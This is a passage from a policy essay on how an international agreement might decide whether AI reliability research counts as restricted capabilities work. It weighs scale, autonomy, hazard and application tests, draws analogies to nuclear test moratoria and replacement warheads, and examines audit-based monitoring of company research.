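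A regulator could wrongly exclude a method from a ban because some methods work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a method is worth 1.1 times the computation in runs of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times in runs of 10²⁵. If the gain rises smoothly in between, it is about 1.8 at 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and 3.1 at 10²⁴, the cap. The method would then pass a twofold limit if tested at the monitoring threshold but exceed it at the cap. A company that wanted approval would therefore test its methods on small models.

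To check the company's figures, an inspector would need ordinary models of different sizes to measure how much each increase in computation improves performance. Nobody could legally train new models above the cap, so the comparison for the strongest permitted models would have to rely on models trained before the ban.

### Autonomy

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, takes AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence" and sees the greatest danger in systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Systems with only one or two of these properties are easier to control, and Aguirre would regulate them less strictly. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, while a chatbot can be general and intelligent without acting on its own.

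This definition strongly supports restricting reliability research. The leading models are already general and in many ways highly intelligent, so autonomy is often the property they lack most, and reliability research is a direct way to increase it. However, the definition was written for finished systems and can give odd results when applied to research. Training an agent to ask before it deletes anything lets its owner leave it running for longer, so a regulator using this test would restrict the training. The regulator would exempt a method that let a chatbot prove much harder theorems in a single answer, because it would not lengthen unsupervised work.

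The result also depends on who owns the agent, because an agent must be more accurate to work unchecked where its errors would do more harm. A regulator would have to choose a success rate and measure how long agents could work at that rate, which nobody has yet done at 99%.

A company could disguise an agent's autonomy by employing someone to approve every action without reading it. An inspector would need records of how long reviewers spent on each action and how often they changed anything. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a measure of how well people oversee agents working inside Anthropic, but it doesn't cover agents run by Anthropic's customers.

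### Hazard

The hazard test is closest to what the MIRI agreement is meant to prevent, but it is the hardest to apply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the best existing attempt to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

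Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. And a company-wide figure doesn't show how much any single project contributed.

For a single project, an inspector could give the same AI research tasks to agents with and without the new method, then compare how much they completed per hour of human attention. This would answer the open question in the table about confidence scores. Good scores could let each researcher supervise many more agents if researchers spend most of their time checking agents' experiments, but would make little difference if they are waiting for chips. Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so such tests may soon need tasks that take weeks.

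The test could restrict far too much. AI laboratories write a lot of software, so anything that makes coding agents more dependable may speed up their research, even if a bank funded the work. The test could also miss a method that was developed for a harmless purpose. The hospital billing team's technique for following hundreds of pages of rules might later help research agents follow an experimental plan.

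Companies could avoid the test by measuring only the dangers their method did not affect. An inspector would therefore need to choose the tasks and see internal results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, on an Anthropic risk report, gives an idea of the access required. Because the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, METR received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

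A regulator could restrict which models companies use for AI research instead of classifying the research itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that for AI research, companies might use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow automated research regardless of why the newest models are better at it. But the rule depends on the model's age, so a company could add new check-and-retry software to an old model and still comply.

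### Application

The application test, which exempts research on agents built for a single use, is attractive because it would let hospitals, banks and airlines improve their own agents. Its worst mistake would be to exempt automated AI researchers, which a company could register as a narrow product because running AI experiments is also a single use. A regulator would have to combine the test with a list of uses that never qualify. The test would also wrongly ban research on general safety methods that would protect every agent, such as resistance to planted instructions.

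A company could also develop a general method but label the work as narrow, for example by moving its reliability team into the billing department. To detect this, an inspector could test the finished model on tasks from other fields. If the project raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on hospital bills and 15 on tax returns, the company had found a general method. If accuracy on tax returns rose by only 1 point, the improvement on hospital bills probably came from knowledge of billing.

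This check works only on the finished model. A team could publish a narrow model and later apply its training method to a general one, so the inspector would also need the training code and data.

### Warhead safety and new warheads

Governments had a similar problem with nuclear weapons. From November 1958 to September 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. American designers worried that an accident could set off the conventional explosive in some warheads and cause a nuclear explosion.

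*Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987), a Los Alamos National Laboratory report by Robert Thorn and Donald Westervelt, describes 35 experiments that the laboratory secretly carried out to investigate this, with President Eisenhower's approval. Each used so little fissile material that the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. The government did not regard the experiments as breaking the nuclear testing moratorium.

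The experiments were meant to improve safety, but their size mattered too. A full nuclear explosion would have broken the moratorium even if it was meant to make warheads safer. The rule therefore combined a purpose test with a limit on physical effect. A regulator might similarly exempt reliability research that produces only a small compute-equivalent gain.

Nuclear powers later gave up on such a limit. During negotiations on a permanent test ban in the 1990s, the United States wanted to allow experiments of up to four pounds, while some other countries wanted higher limits. In August 1995 President Clinton supported a ban on any nuclear explosion, however small, which at least set a limit that was easy to define.

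A second dispute was over whether a replacement warhead counted as upkeep or as a new weapon. In 2004 Congress funded the Reliable Replacement Warhead programme to make existing weapons more reliable, longer-lasting and easier to certify without tests. In 2007 the government chose a design to replace some warheads on submarine missiles. Jonathan Medalia followed the debate in reports for the Congressional Research Service. Supporters called the warhead a replacement because it would have the same military mission and make a return to testing less likely. Critics called it a new weapon because its design was new, and some doubted that the old warheads needed replacing.

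Congress refused to fund the programme for 2008, and the Obama administration ended it the following year. Its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review ruled out new warheads, new military missions and new military capabilities. Engineers could extend the life of existing warheads using nuclear components based on tested designs, but replacing those components required authorisation from the president and approval by Congress. The administration thus settled the dispute over what counted as "new" partly by requiring higher-level approval for bigger changes.

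The comparison between nuclear warheads and AI agents fails in several ways. Owners give an agent more work when it is more reliable, but a government doesn't fire a warhead more often because it is safer. AI capability has no unit of measurement comparable to the pounds of TNT that officials use for nuclear energy. Only a few government laboratories can build nuclear warheads, while many people can write checking software and copy it for almost nothing. A more reliable agent might also help design its successor, which a safer warhead can't do.

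### Monitoring without a ban

If officials can't tell whether a project is dangerous, they could let it continue and monitor it. Both MIRI drafts have a controlled category for such projects, and the tests could determine how closely to monitor each one. For example, a regulator could require every reliability team to register, measure general capability before and after the project, and apply the expensive hazard test only if capability or unsupervised work increased noticeably. Work on hospital billing would then need little more than registration, while work on check and retry would get a full review.

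Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, for example, companies would routinely log each research job with its owner, code and data, and publish a report, perhaps every two weeks, breaking down how they used their computing power. The report would also describe about 30 projects the company had classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it used. An outside auditor would check the report.

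A mislabelled project that used 1% of the non-capabilities computing power would have about a 26% chance of appearing in any one report, and would almost certainly appear within a year. One that used 0.1% would have a 3% chance per report and 54% per year. The auditor would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

This kind of sampling can miss small reliability projects. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little computing power as negligible, which is reasonable when the aim is to slow a whole company. But many of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave large gains for less than 1% of the original training cost, although the experiments that produced them may have cost much more. To catch such techniques, a regulator would have to choose some projects by their likely effect as well as their size.

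Publication could replace some of the inspections. Lifland and colleagues propose reserving perhaps 25% of companies' computing power for transparent safety work and requiring the companies to publish its code and outputs, with limited exceptions. Auditors would not have to separate safety from capability research, because a company would have little reason to develop a commercial advantage it had to give away. But publication would give dangerous methods to everyone, including countries outside the agreement. The rule would suit research on resistance to planted instructions but not research on check and retry.

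Inspectors could instead see the work in confidence. Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. But the public and other governments may then have to trust conclusions without seeing most of the evidence, as the redactions in METR's report show. Under an international agreement, inspectors from a rival country might also learn the methods they were supposed to keep from spreading.

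Limits on algorithmic research are hard to verify, which is a problem for both monitoring and a ban. But researchers have less reason to hide a project they may legally continue, so monitoring could give officials a better view of reliability research than a ban would. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, values having the option to stop AI development if stronger evidence of danger appears. A register of current projects would make it easier to use that option quickly.

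Monitoring is a worse choice if a single missed project could do enormous harm. Suppose one reliability project in 200 produces a sudden jump in automated AI research, and monitors stop 80% of these jumps in time. A perfectly effective ban would give up 199 harmless projects to remove the 20% chance that monitors fail to stop the jump. The ban would be worthwhile only if an unstopped jump did at least about 1,000 times as much harm as the average harmless project did good. If monitors stopped only half of the jumps, the ratio would be about 400. People who think such a jump could lead to human extinction would put the ratio far higher than either figure, so they would want a ban unless monitoring was almost perfect.
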